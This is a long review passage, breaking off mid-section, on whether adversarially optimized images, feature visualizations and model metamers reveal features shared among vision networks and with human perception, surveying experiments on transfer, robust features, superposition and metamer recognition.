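# Whether inputs optimized against one model reveal concepts shared by other models or humans

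## Optimized inputs and what their transfer could show

An optimized input is an image, sound or text that a search has altered step by step until a neural network responds to it in a chosen way. The search changes only the input, not the network, which is called the generating model. Any other network, person or animal that later receives the input is an observer. The input transfers if it has the intended effect on an observer that played no part in making it.

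Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported an early case of transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each of six small classifiers of handwritten digits, they built slightly altered digits that the classifier always misclassified, then tested them on the other five. Error rates on the other classifiers ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Some of the altered digits also caused errors in networks trained on an entirely separate set of examples. The classifiers therefore had something in common, but it is harder to determine what that was, and harder still when the comparison is with a person.

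### How a search changes an input

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, one for each color value of each pixel. The first stage computes many weighted sums of those numbers and applies a simple function to each sum, often one that turns negative values into zero. Each later stage does the same to the previous stage's results, with different weights. A stage's output numbers are its activations, and together they make up the network's representation of the input at that stage, written φ(x) below. The last stage produces one score per class. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

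Training sets a model's weights by gradient descent. For each labelled example, the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is wrong. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The same method can be applied to an input image. The program holds the weights fixed, calculates how the loss would change if each pixel were slightly brighter, and adjusts the pixels.

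$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,\nabla_x L(x_t)$$

Here L is whatever quantity the researcher wants to make small, the gradient ∇ₓL lists how sensitive L is to each number in the input, and η sets the size of the step. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes the procedure as close kin to ordinary training, with the input moving and the parameters frozen. (Some searches do without gradients. They try a batch of candidates, keep what scores well and breed the next batch from it.)

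If the network's response does not depend on some aspect of the input, the gradient for that aspect is zero, so the update rule leaves it at its starting value.

### Four kinds of optimized input

**Feature visualization** looks for the input that drives one part of a network as hard as possible. With aᵢ(x) for the activation of unit i, the objective is

$$\max_x \; a_i(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

The prior R(x) penalizes inputs that look unnatural, and λ sets how heavily. The target can include more than one unit. For instance, *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximizes the summed activation of several neurons, and its prior fixes the strength of each spatial frequency in the image so that only the phases can change. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that without any prior, the search mostly yields noise and fine-grained patterns that activate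 the network strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph. Priors range from a mild penalty on differences between neighboring pixels to an image generator trained on real photographs. Stronger priors give prettier pictures but make it unclear which parts came from the network rather than the prior.

Asking observers what a feature visualization depicts is the loosest of the four tests, because there is often no correct answer to score responses against unless the unit stands for a class.

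**An adversarial perturbation** is a small change δ to an existing input x that moves the network's answer. In the targeted version, the search aims at one particular wrong class t:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta,\,t)$$

L is now the network's loss when t is treated as the correct label, and ε limits the size of the change to the image. The limit may apply to each pixel separately or to the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. This distinction comes up again below.

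In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used only a weighted sum to explain how a tiny change to each input number can have a large effect. Suppose the response is w·x, with n input numbers and weights of average magnitude m. Shifting every input number by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the response by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n even though no pixel changes by more than ε, and a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has an n of about 150,000. They tested this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. Shifts of a quarter of the pixel range raised the error to 99%, though people could still read the digits easily.

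A targeted perturbation transfers to an observer network if that network also classifies the image as the target class t. Some experiments count any wrong answer as a success, which is a weaker test because a network can misclassify an altered image for many reasons. People are usually expected to keep seeing the original class. If the limit on the perturbation's size is loose enough that people also start to see t, the search has simply produced a picture of t.

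**A model metamer** is an input that differs from a natural one but produces nearly the same activations at a chosen stage. The search starts from noise and looks for an x′ that matches the natural reference x:

$$\min_{x'} \; \frac{\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|}{\|\varphi(x)\|}$$

Dividing by the size of the original activations makes the score comparable between stages. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran this optimization for 24,000 steps per input. They kept a result only if it matched the reference far better than random pairs of natural inputs match each other, and if the network gave the result and the reference the same label. People then sorted the images into 16 everyday categories, and found metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks nearly unrecognizable.

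The observer only has to put the metamer in the same class as the reference, even if the two look different. People can tell two pictures of a dog apart by many details that have no bearing on its being a dog, so requiring the pictures to look identical would fail networks for the wrong reason. The test exposes an invariance in the network, a change to the input that leaves its representation the same, and checks whether the observer has that invariance too.

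Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, show that this search is closely related to the previous one. Their program finds invariances by moving an image as far as possible from a reference while keeping a unit's activation steady. It finds adversarial images by keeping the image as close as possible to the reference while changing the activation. Both objectives use the same two distances, with the signs swapped.

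**A controversial stimulus** needs two networks from the start. The search looks for an input that network A confidently assigns to class a and network B confidently assigns to class b:

$$\max_x \; \min\{\,p_A(a\mid x),\; p_B(b\mid x)\,\}$$

Taking the smaller of the two probabilities means an image scores high only if both networks are confident. This method, from *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019), is appealing because nobody has to decide the right answer in advance. The networks disagree, so a person's judgment of the image must count against at least one of them, and can count against both. When people rated how likely each digit was to be present, many of the images made from pairs of ordinary classifiers looked like no digit at all. Some of the more robust networks in that comparison came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), whose training method is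 described below.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, use a slightly different setup. They minimize −log p_A(a) − log p_B(b) by searching over the inputs of an image generator, so that the resulting images contain object-like forms. People then choose between a and b, with no "neither" option, so every answer agrees with one network or the other.

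### A toy example with two numbers

Real networks have too many inputs to follow by hand, so this made-up example uses two. Every input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂). In natural inputs the two numbers are always equal, and the class is their sign, so (1, 1) is positive and (−0.4, −0.4) is negative. Network A uses only x₁, network B uses only x₂, and a person uses the average of the two.

All three give exactly the same response to natural inputs, so no test limited to natural inputs could tell them apart.

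A search for a metamer of the reference (1, 1) starts from the noise (0.2, −0.7) and tries to match A's response to the reference, which is 1. Only x₁ affects A's response, so the search changes only x₁. It ends at (1, −0.7), where A's response is exactly 1 but B classifies the input as negative. The table compares this search with three others that start from the same noise.

| Search | Result | A reads | B reads | Person reads |
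|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting noise) | (0.2, −0.7) | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.25 |
| Match A | (1, −0.7) | 1 | −0.7 | 0.15 |
| Match A and B together | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match A, with x₁ = x₂ enforced | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Match a network that reads the average | (1.45, 0.55) | 1.45 | 0.55 | 1 |

Matching both networks at once gives (1, 1), which both networks and the person classify correctly. But because the optimization also used B, only the person's correct answer is evidence of transfer.

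Enforcing x₁ = x₂ also gives (1, 1). This constraint is a perfect prior because it confines the search to natural inputs. A is unchanged and its output still doesn't depend on x₂, but no one could tell that from (1, 1) alone. Feather and colleagues left priors out of their main experiments for this reason. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) object to priors on the related ground that they hide features ordinary networks use.

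The last row has a different network, which uses the average of the two numbers. It is equally sensitive to both, so the search raises each by 1.25 and stops at (1.45, 0.55). Every observer classifies this input correctly without relying on a prior or on B.

Agreement on natural inputs, transfer, help from a prior, and a change in the network are easy to confuse. The toy example has complete agreement on natural inputs without transfer. It also has two recognizable results, one of which comes entirely from the prior and the other from the network. We can't tell from a finished input which of these produced it unless we know how the search ran.

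*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for counting the free directions, those in which the input can change without noticeably changing the representation. The paper studies networks that take graphs as input, but the formula is general. If the input has d numbers and the representation responds to r independent directions of change, there are d − r free directions close to the reference. For A that is 2 − 1 = 1, the line of all points (1, anything). For A and B together it is zero, which is why that search had to land on (1, 1). For an image classifier with 150,528 input numbers, matching the 1,000 final class scores leaves at least 149,528 free directions.

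The network that computes the average has one free direction, as A does, so its metamers are just as plentiful. They lie along the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, where the person's response does not change either, so the person recognizes every one of them. B may not. For example, a search that starts from (0.2, −3) ends at (2.6, −0.6), where the person's response is 1 and B's is negative. The success with B in the table depended on a starting point whose two numbers were less than 2 apart.

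Something like the stranded x₂ shows up in real images. Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph and optimized it to match an ordinary network's late activations for an unrelated target image. The results tended to look like the starting photograph.

### Changing the network by adversarial training

How might a network come to read the average? The change that researchers have tried most is adversarial training, which means training on perturbed inputs with their original labels. Mądry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a contest between two searches:

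$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner search looks for the perturbation δ, within an allowed set S, that most increases the loss on a training image x with label y. It takes gradient steps on the image, returning the perturbation to S whenever a step takes it outside. The outer search then adjusts the weights θ so that the network labels the perturbed image correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that an earlier version, which used a single gradient step instead of the inner search, cut one digit classifier's error on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

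If the input in the toy world is (1, 1), an adversary has to move x₁ by 1 to bring A's response down to zero. To do the same to the network that reads the average, it has to move both numbers by 1, a straight-line distance of √2, or about 1.41. So if S limits straight-line distance, the averaging network is harder to fool, and adversarial training favors it. If S limits each number separately, both networks can be fooled at the same limit, and adversarial training favors neither. Even in this simple case, whether adversarial training pushes a network toward the human way of reading an input depends on which perturbations it guards against.

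### What would count as a shared concept

In this discussion, two systems share a concept if they draw the same distinction on unusual inputs as well as usual ones. A and B do not share a concept in this sense, because although they agree on every natural input, they disagree wherever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, which is half of the plane.

Testing for shared concepts requires unusual inputs because any two accurate classifiers must mostly agree on ordinary test images, whatever concepts they use. Golan and colleagues give the example of a network that tells pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, since owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. The network could score very well without learning the difference between a pet and a wild animal.

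Sharing in this sense comes in degrees and depends on which unusual inputs one tries. People do not fully agree with each other about strange images, so full agreement between a model and people is not a realistic standard.

Agreement between models needs to be measured separately from agreement between models and people. In the toy world, A and B disagree with each other on half of the plane, but each disagrees with the person on only a quarter of it. If B also read x₁, the two networks would agree everywhere and every input made for one would work on the other, but neither would be any closer to the person. Reznik and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement for 17 adversarially trained classifiers, using images they had optimized to make other classifiers disagree. With two categories to choose from, pairs of classifiers agreed 67.2% of the time, a classifier and a person 67.3%, and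 two people 81.3%.

The literature offers three competing readings of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues defend the shared-features reading, in which networks learn the same predictive patterns from their data, including patterns that people cannot see, and an input that manipulates such a pattern works on all of them. Feather and colleagues use their metamers to support the quirks reading, in which optimization mostly finds invariances peculiar to the generating model, so the resulting inputs fail on other networks and on people. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) presents the shared-behavior reading, in which similar data and training lead networks to compute similar functions from input to answer. On this reading, transfer is evidence of similar functions but not of similar representations.

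A toy example also illustrates the shared-behavior reading. Where A stores x₁, another network stores −x₁ and flips the sign at the last step. Every input made for A has its full effect on the other network. But adding 1 to the stored number raises A's response and lowers the other network's. Gupta and colleagues prove the general case, for representations that differ by any invertible linear map. By the definition above, the two toy networks share a concept completely because they give the same answer to every possible input, but a researcher who applied a measurement of one network's internals to the other would get the sign wrong.

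## The case that optimized inputs expose features many networks share

When Ilyas and colleagues wrote in 2019, most researchers treated adversarial perturbations as aberrations caused by the geometry of high-dimensional inputs or by chance patterns in the training set. Chance patterns should differ between training sets, so they do not easily explain why perturbations optimized against one model also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbations transferred between classifiers trained on entirely separate examples, and Goodfellow and colleagues saw transfer again in 2014.

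Perturbations still transfer between newer networks, though the rate depends heavily on the search method. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) perturbed 1,000 photographs against ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and counted any wrong answer as a success. A plain gradient search fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6% of the time. The same perturbed images fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, and ViT, a transformer that reads an image as a sequence of patches, only 7.5% of the time. A more elaborate gradient method called GRA raised the rates to 84.6% for VGG-16 and 46.3% for ViT. Both methods were tested on the same networks with the same limit on perturbation size, so a low transfer rate may reflect a poor search rather than a lack of shared features.

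Ilyas and colleagues argue that the networks use the same predictive patterns in the photographs, some too faint for people to notice.

### Robust and non-robust features

A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

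$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if that still holds after an adversary picks the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the correct class on ordinary inputs but not on inputs with small adversarial changes. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a texture that predicts the class equally well.

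The two-number world from the previous section has both robust and non-robust features. Its natural inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the adversary can move an input a straight-line distance of 1.2, it can push x₁ from 1 to −0.2, so x₁ is non-robust. It can push the average of the two numbers only from 1 to about 0.15, so the average is robust. The two features agree on every natural input.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects to the definition on this point. He argues that for every robust feature, some non-robust feature matches it on all the data, so the definition cannot separate data with brittle patterns from data without them. The objection is sound, so the case has to rest on experiments.

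### Training a network on wrong labels

The main experiment starts with a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ilyas and colleagues take each training image, pick a target class, and add a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as the target. They then relabel the image with the target class, so a photograph that still looks like a dog to people might now be labeled "cat". They train a new network from scratch on only these perturbed images and their new labels, then test it on unperturbed photographs with correct labels.

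With randomly chosen targets, the new network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% for training on the original data.

This implies that the perturbations carry class information. With random targets, the visible content of an image has almost no relation to its new label, but the perturbation does. The test photographs contain no perturbations, so if the perturbations were noise that affected only the first network, the new network could memorize them but would fail on the test. It can succeed only if the perturbations toward "cat" contain something that real photographs of cats also contain.

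A second, harsher version relabels every image as the next class in a fixed order, so the visible content consistently predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from what people can see would put every test photograph in the next class and score close to zero. The new network scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the second.

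Two replies offer other explanations for these accuracies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also add faint traces of robust features, and found that such traces could account for at least 23.5% accuracy out of 88%. This weakens the evidence from the random version but has little effect on the next-class version, where much stronger visible content counteracts those traces. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it too generalized to the original test set. He treats the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from errors. If that were the whole explanation, any perturbation that fooled the first network should work, since the new label is always that network's own wrong answer. Nakkiran's experiments, described below, show that some do not.

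### Features that people cannot see

A person looking through the relabelled images would call nearly every label a mistake. Two networks trained on them could still correctly agree about which test photographs show cats, using evidence that no person could point to. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and call adversarial vulnerability a human-centric phenomenon, because a feature counts as brittle only by a standard of similarity that people chose.

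If networks improve partly by getting better at detecting faint patterns, they can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Even at its strongest, then, the shared-features interpretation supports convergence only among models. It gives no reason to expect convergence with people, and for non-robust features it gives a reason to expect divergence.

Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the invisible features from the data by optimizing images to match the late activations of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on those images produced a network with some resistance to perturbations, but the resistance was limited. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy under perturbations of up to 3/255 of the pixel range, compared with 83.2% for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. Crawford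 and colleagues conclude that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, because robust features are themselves built out of many non-robust ones. If so, the two kinds are harder to separate than their definitions suggest.

### Perturbations that carry no class information

Nakkiran set out to find perturbations that work on one network and mean nothing to any other. He trained ten extra copies of the target network from different random starting weights. His search then lowered two losses together, the target network's loss on the wrong class and the copies' average loss on the right class:

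$$L(f,\,x',\,t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i,\,x',\,y)\big]$$

The resulting images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. A freshly trained network assigned them the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new network learned almost nothing about the true classes.

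| Experiment on CIFAR-10 | Perturbations | Accuracy, random label | Accuracy, next-class label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Crawford and colleagues | ordinary | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues | made not to transfer | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Nakkiran, per-pixel limit | ordinary | – | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran, per-pixel limit | made not to transfer | – | 2.5% |

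These perturbations are also at least a partial answer to Wallace's point, because the new network fails even though the labels are still the first network's wrong answers.

Nakkiran also showed that overfitting alone can make a network vulnerable, using a task with no brittle pattern to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten is wrong. A simple linear rule withstands shifts of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a ResNet18 trained until it fit 10,000 such images, including the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a shift of 0.01.

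In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all perturbations exploit useful features. They also use Nakkiran's result to support their own case. In their original paper, they trained five network designs on the next-class images, and the designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the first network's perturbations. Nakkiran's images fit this trend, since they don't fool other networks and networks don't learn from them. I find no good answer to this argument in the exchange. Nakkiran refutes the idea that all perturbations are features, but the same result strengthens the link between features and transfer.

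Crawford and colleagues estimated how often an ordinary search finds each of the two kinds by testing perturbations on four more copies of each attacked network. They scored how much each perturbation changed the copies' answers, where 0 means no change and 1 means as large a change as swapping in a real image of the target class. At a limit of 3/255, 39.6% of successful perturbations scored below 0.1, which makes them quirks of the attacked network. At 8/255, only 0.2% did. Raising the limit therefore seems to favor patterns that the copies also use over quirks.

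This measure comes close to assuming what it should test, since it counts a feature as real if it affects other copies. In a more independent check, they applied the random flips, crops, rotations and color changes from training to the perturbed images. The network still chose the target class 95.1% of the time with ordinary perturbations, but it went back to the correct answer 85.7% of the time with perturbations made not to transfer.

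### Do the features matter beyond labelled training?

All these networks learned from labelled images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether non-robust features also help methods that learn without labels. The three methods were SimCLR, which learns to represent altered copies of the same image alike; MAE, which fills in hidden patches; and DDPM, which removes added noise. Each trained on images that carried only a standard network's non-robust features. Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the resulting representations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved from natural images. On CIFAR-10 the lowest ratio across the methods was 0.307, compared with 0.791 for images built from robust features. Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that happens to predict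 the label.

This may be too harsh. In their non-robust images, the visible content is unrelated to the label, and training without labels does little to favor a faint pattern over the obvious picture. A low ratio could mean that the method failed to encode a real pattern.

Their transfer test is harder to dismiss. Perturbations made for a supervised ResNet-50 transferred well to supervised networks with quite different architectures, but poorly to a ResNet-50 trained by SimCLR. The training method mattered more than the architecture. The claim that networks share features therefore needs qualifying, because much of the evidence for it comes from networks trained on the same task.

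### Features packed into overlapping directions

A different objection is that networks do share features, but their brittleness comes from how they represent those features rather than from the data. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then overlap, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) shows that this overlap is enough to produce adversarial perturbations.

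For example, a hypothetical network that has to represent evidence for four classes in two dimensions could put cat opposite truck and dog opposite ship. Its cat score would then be cat evidence minus truck evidence, and its dog score would be dog evidence minus ship evidence. For an image with cat evidence 1 and dog evidence 0.8, it would correctly answer "cat". Adding 0.3 of truck evidence would lower the cat score to 0.7, so the network would answer "dog" even though cat evidence is still the strongest in the image.

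A second network, with cat opposite ship and dog opposite truck, would give the same altered image a cat score of 1 and a dog score of 0.5, so the perturbation backfires. The perturbation transfers perfectly to a third network that rotates the first network's arrangement by any angle, because the two networks give the same scores.

Stevinson and colleagues derive the best perturbation for linear networks of this kind. To move the answer from class j to class k, the evidence for each class i should change in proportion to

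$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot (\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_j)$$

where each **w** is the direction that represents a class. Ordinary gradient searches found almost exactly these perturbations, with cosine similarities of 0.92 or more. When the network had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

Transfer depended on correlations in the training data. When the inputs varied independently, each network arranged its features differently and only 5% of perturbations transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%, and a correlation pattern across all classes made the arrangements nearly identical, with 98% transfer. The networks were all over 95% accurate, so even those with 5% transfer relied on much the same evidence. A failure to transfer therefore does not prove that two networks lack common features, since they may have arranged the same features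 differently.

How far this applies to real classifiers is less certain. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed an image transformer's last stage to two dimensions for ten classes, the overlap between class directions predicted the perturbations' side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. They claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but do not claim that it is necessary.

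Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small models, they found that more superposition meant more vulnerability, and that adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, they could only alter robustness and look for indirect signs of superposition. They also suggest that the relabelling result occurs because perturbations combine circuits that are useful in themselves.

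The four-class example shows this. By the formula, the best move from cat to dog adds dog and truck evidence and removes cat and ship evidence, in equal amounts. From truck to dog, the signs for cat and truck swap. From ship to dog, cat and truck evidence don't change. Averaged over the three starting classes, the cat and truck changes cancel, leaving added dog evidence and removed ship evidence. A new network trained on the relabelled images would correctly learn that dog evidence indicates a dog. The relabelling experiment therefore doesn't distinguish brittle patterns in the data from robust patterns that a network has packed too tightly.

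### Matching units and concepts across networks

Interpretability researchers make a similar claim, called universality, about the insides of networks. They propose that separately trained networks form the same features, so a feature found in one should have a counterpart in another. Whether this is true is an empirical question.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) looked for matching single units across eight vision models, including classifiers, self-supervised networks and image generators. The method feeds the same images to a generator and another model, then correlates each unit's activations with those of every unit in the other model, across images and positions. Two units match if each is among the other's five most correlated units. The matches that held across several models typically represented about 50 concepts per dataset, such as a person's head, a fish, an outline or a skin tone.

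A search then optimized a generator's input until the generator's matched units reproduced the activations seen in the other model. For one match, the resulting pictures suggested the concept "red", where photographs alone might have suggested "hat". Because a generator produced the pictures, their realism is not evidence about the matched units.

The matching method could not compare two generators directly, and it did not work on diffusion models. It also picked up coincidences. In an image of a dog with its mouth closed, one matched pair responded where the tongue would normally be.

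Fifty concepts is a small number compared with the thousands of units in such models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) measured how the number of matching neurons changes with model size, in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They used a stricter rule, counting two neurons as a match only if each was the other's closest. Matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At those rates, a model with fifty times as many neurons has only 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the share of neurons that match falls to between a seventh and a third of its previous level. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend, so the matching rule alone does not create the pattern.

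Larger models have more neurons in common, which supports the case for shared features, but a larger proportion of their neurons match nothing, which counts against it. Dravid and colleagues found that the matched neurons became more selective as models grew. They propose that the most important features are each represented by a nearly dedicated neuron, while the rest stay mixed together in ways that differ by network. If so, an unmatched neuron could still represent shared features, but in a mixture not found in any other network's neurons.

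Sparse autoencoders are small networks designed to separate such mixtures. They rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where each entry ideally represents one concept. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of 6,144 concepts for the vision models DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. During training, the autoencoder had to reconstruct all three models' activations from those of one model chosen at random.

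More than 1,000 concepts were active about equally often in each model. This is weak evidence because the models could be responding to different images. The authors therefore also counted how often each concept was active in all three models at once. Roughly the top 100 concepts were active in all three 50% to 80% of the times they were active in a given model. Across the larger set they examined, the average was 27% for DinoV2, 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT. Some concepts appeared only in DinoV2, such as lines converging toward a vanishing point.

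The training procedure rewards agreement between models, so it may have produced some of the agreement itself. To check, Thasarathan and colleagues trained a separate dictionary for each model and looked for the same concepts there. They counted a concept as recovered if it had a match with cosine similarity above 0.5. By that measure, they recovered 38% of the joint dictionary's concepts for ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP, while random dictionaries recovered none. The concepts most often active in all three models were also more likely to reappear. These results support a shared core, but most of the joint dictionary had no close counterpart in the separate ones.

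After building the dictionary, they ran what they call coordinated activation maximization, which makes one feature visualization per model for a given concept, using the same prior each time. The pictures for "curves" or "keypads" look alike across models, though some details differ. DinoV2's simpler shapes are larger, and some models' pictures for "brown grass" contain birds. But each picture is optimized only against its own model. The procedure does not require the picture made for SigLIP to activate the same concept in ViT, so the resemblance does not yet show that the pictures transfer between models.

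### What the view predicts

Swapping those pictures between models would directly test whether a matched concept is shared. If it is, the picture optimized for it in one model should activate its counterpart in another more reliably than a picture made for an unmatched concept. Inputs optimized against several networks at once should also transfer to new networks more often than inputs optimized against one, because exploiting a quirk of one network does little to meet the objective on the others. Transfer should weaken as training data and objectives diverge, as Li and colleagues found, even between networks with the same architecture.

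The view predicts that people will respond to inputs that alter robust features and mostly miss those that alter non-robust ones, so adversarial training should bring a network's optimized inputs closer to what people recognize. Other standard networks should respond to both kinds of input. The view would be hard to defend if inputs optimized for one standard network had as little effect on other standard networks as on people, even when the search was broad enough to find shared features.

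## The case that optimized inputs expose the quirks of one network

Metamers from the late stages of standard networks are mostly unrecognizable to people and to other networks. This suggests that the optimization relied on something peculiar to the network it ran on, since an image optimized against one network should usually work on the others if they mostly use the same features. The use of metamers began in research on human color vision.

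### From color matching to model metamers

Each of the eye's three types of cone cell reduces the light that reaches it to a single number, the strength of its response. A light measured at 31 wavelengths is a list of 31 numbers, so by the formula d − r from the first section, it can change in 31 − 3 = 28 independent ways without changing any cone's response. Two lights that differ only in those ways are physically different but look the same, and are called metamers. Researchers later made metamers for texture and for the edges of the visual field, where people don't notice large changes to a pattern as long as certain averages stay the same.

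Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, tested metamers generated from trained image and speech networks. People recognized metamers from early layers but not from deep ones, and recognition by other networks dropped off at roughly the same depth. People only had to name the object or word, which is a looser test than the classical one, where they must be unable to tell the metamer from the original. A network that fails the looser test would also fail the classical one, because anyone who can't recognize a metamer can tell it apart from the original.

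In the reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published under the same title, one referee noted that some metamers' activations correlated with the original's at only about 0.9. The search also seemed to work less well for deeper layers. Perhaps people failed to recognize the metamers from those layers because the search had not matched their activations closely enough to the original's.

### The 2023 experiments

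Feather and colleagues addressed this worry in 2023 by discarding metamers that matched poorly or got a different label, under the selection rules described in the first section. A metamer had to match its original better than a million random pairs of natural inputs matched each other on three measures, two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. Most metamers had correlations close to 1, and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which ones people could recognize. The referee's explanation therefore looks unlikely, though such a search never reaches an exact match.

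Every search started from white noise so that the starting point would not favor any class. In a network that passes activations only forward, two inputs that produce the same activations at one stage also produce the same activations at every later stage. The stage at which people stop recognizing metamers is therefore a clue to where the network starts discarding information that people need for recognition.

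In the image task, participants saw a photograph or metamer for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 category icons. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In the speech task, they heard a two-second clip and typed the word in the middle of it, choosing from 793 possible words, so guessing would almost never succeed. Each experiment had about 20 participants. Each person was given only one version of each of the 400 originals, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering the photograph it came from.

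Feather and colleagues first tested five standard image networks, then five more trained on larger datasets. For all ten, human recognition of the metamers fell from stage to stage and was close to chance by the last stages. The networks still classified their own metamers correctly, as the selection rule more or less guaranteed. People's wrong answers to the late-stage images had no detectable pattern, so the images seem not to have resembled anything in particular. If bear metamers had looked like dogs, for example, participants would have tended to make the same mistake. The two speech networks gave the same result, and their late-stage metamers sounded like noise.

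The larger datasets had not helped, so a shortage of training images is not an obvious cause. Feather and colleagues looked at two other suspects:

- Labels. A network that learns from labels may throw away everything except the class. They tested SimCLR and three other self-supervised networks, which learn without labels. Some had more recognizable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition still approached guessing at the end.
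- Texture. Standard networks tend to classify by texture, where people rely more on shape. Training on photographs repainted in different styles reduces this tendency. It made no detectable difference to how recognizable the metamers were.

For all five adversarially trained image networks, people recognized the metamers significantly better than those of the standard network with the same architecture. Training with random perturbations of the same size had no such benefit, so training on noisy images isn't enough. In the speech networks, adversarial training helped more when the perturbations altered the cochleagram, a picture of sound energy by frequency and time, than when they altered the raw waveform.

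People still recognized late-stage metamers much less well than natural images and sounds, and with only 16 categories to choose from, they can score above chance even on badly distorted pictures. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. "We don't really know why it has that effect," Feather said in *Study*, a McGovern Institute news article about the work.

The metamers of adversarially trained networks may be easier to recognize simply because they are smoother. To test this, Feather and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the search on a standard AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The penalized metamers were easier to recognize than the unpenalized ones, but harder than those of the adversarially trained network. The penalty also made it harder to match the network's responses. At its strongest setting, only 2 of 400 metamers from an early stage of AlexNet passed the selection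 rules. Smoothness therefore explains at most part of the improvement.

### What other networks make of the metamers

These results show a gap between networks and people, but the gap could come from quirks specific to each network or from something all standard networks share but people don't. To find out which, Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all their other networks for the same type of input and averaged the accuracy.

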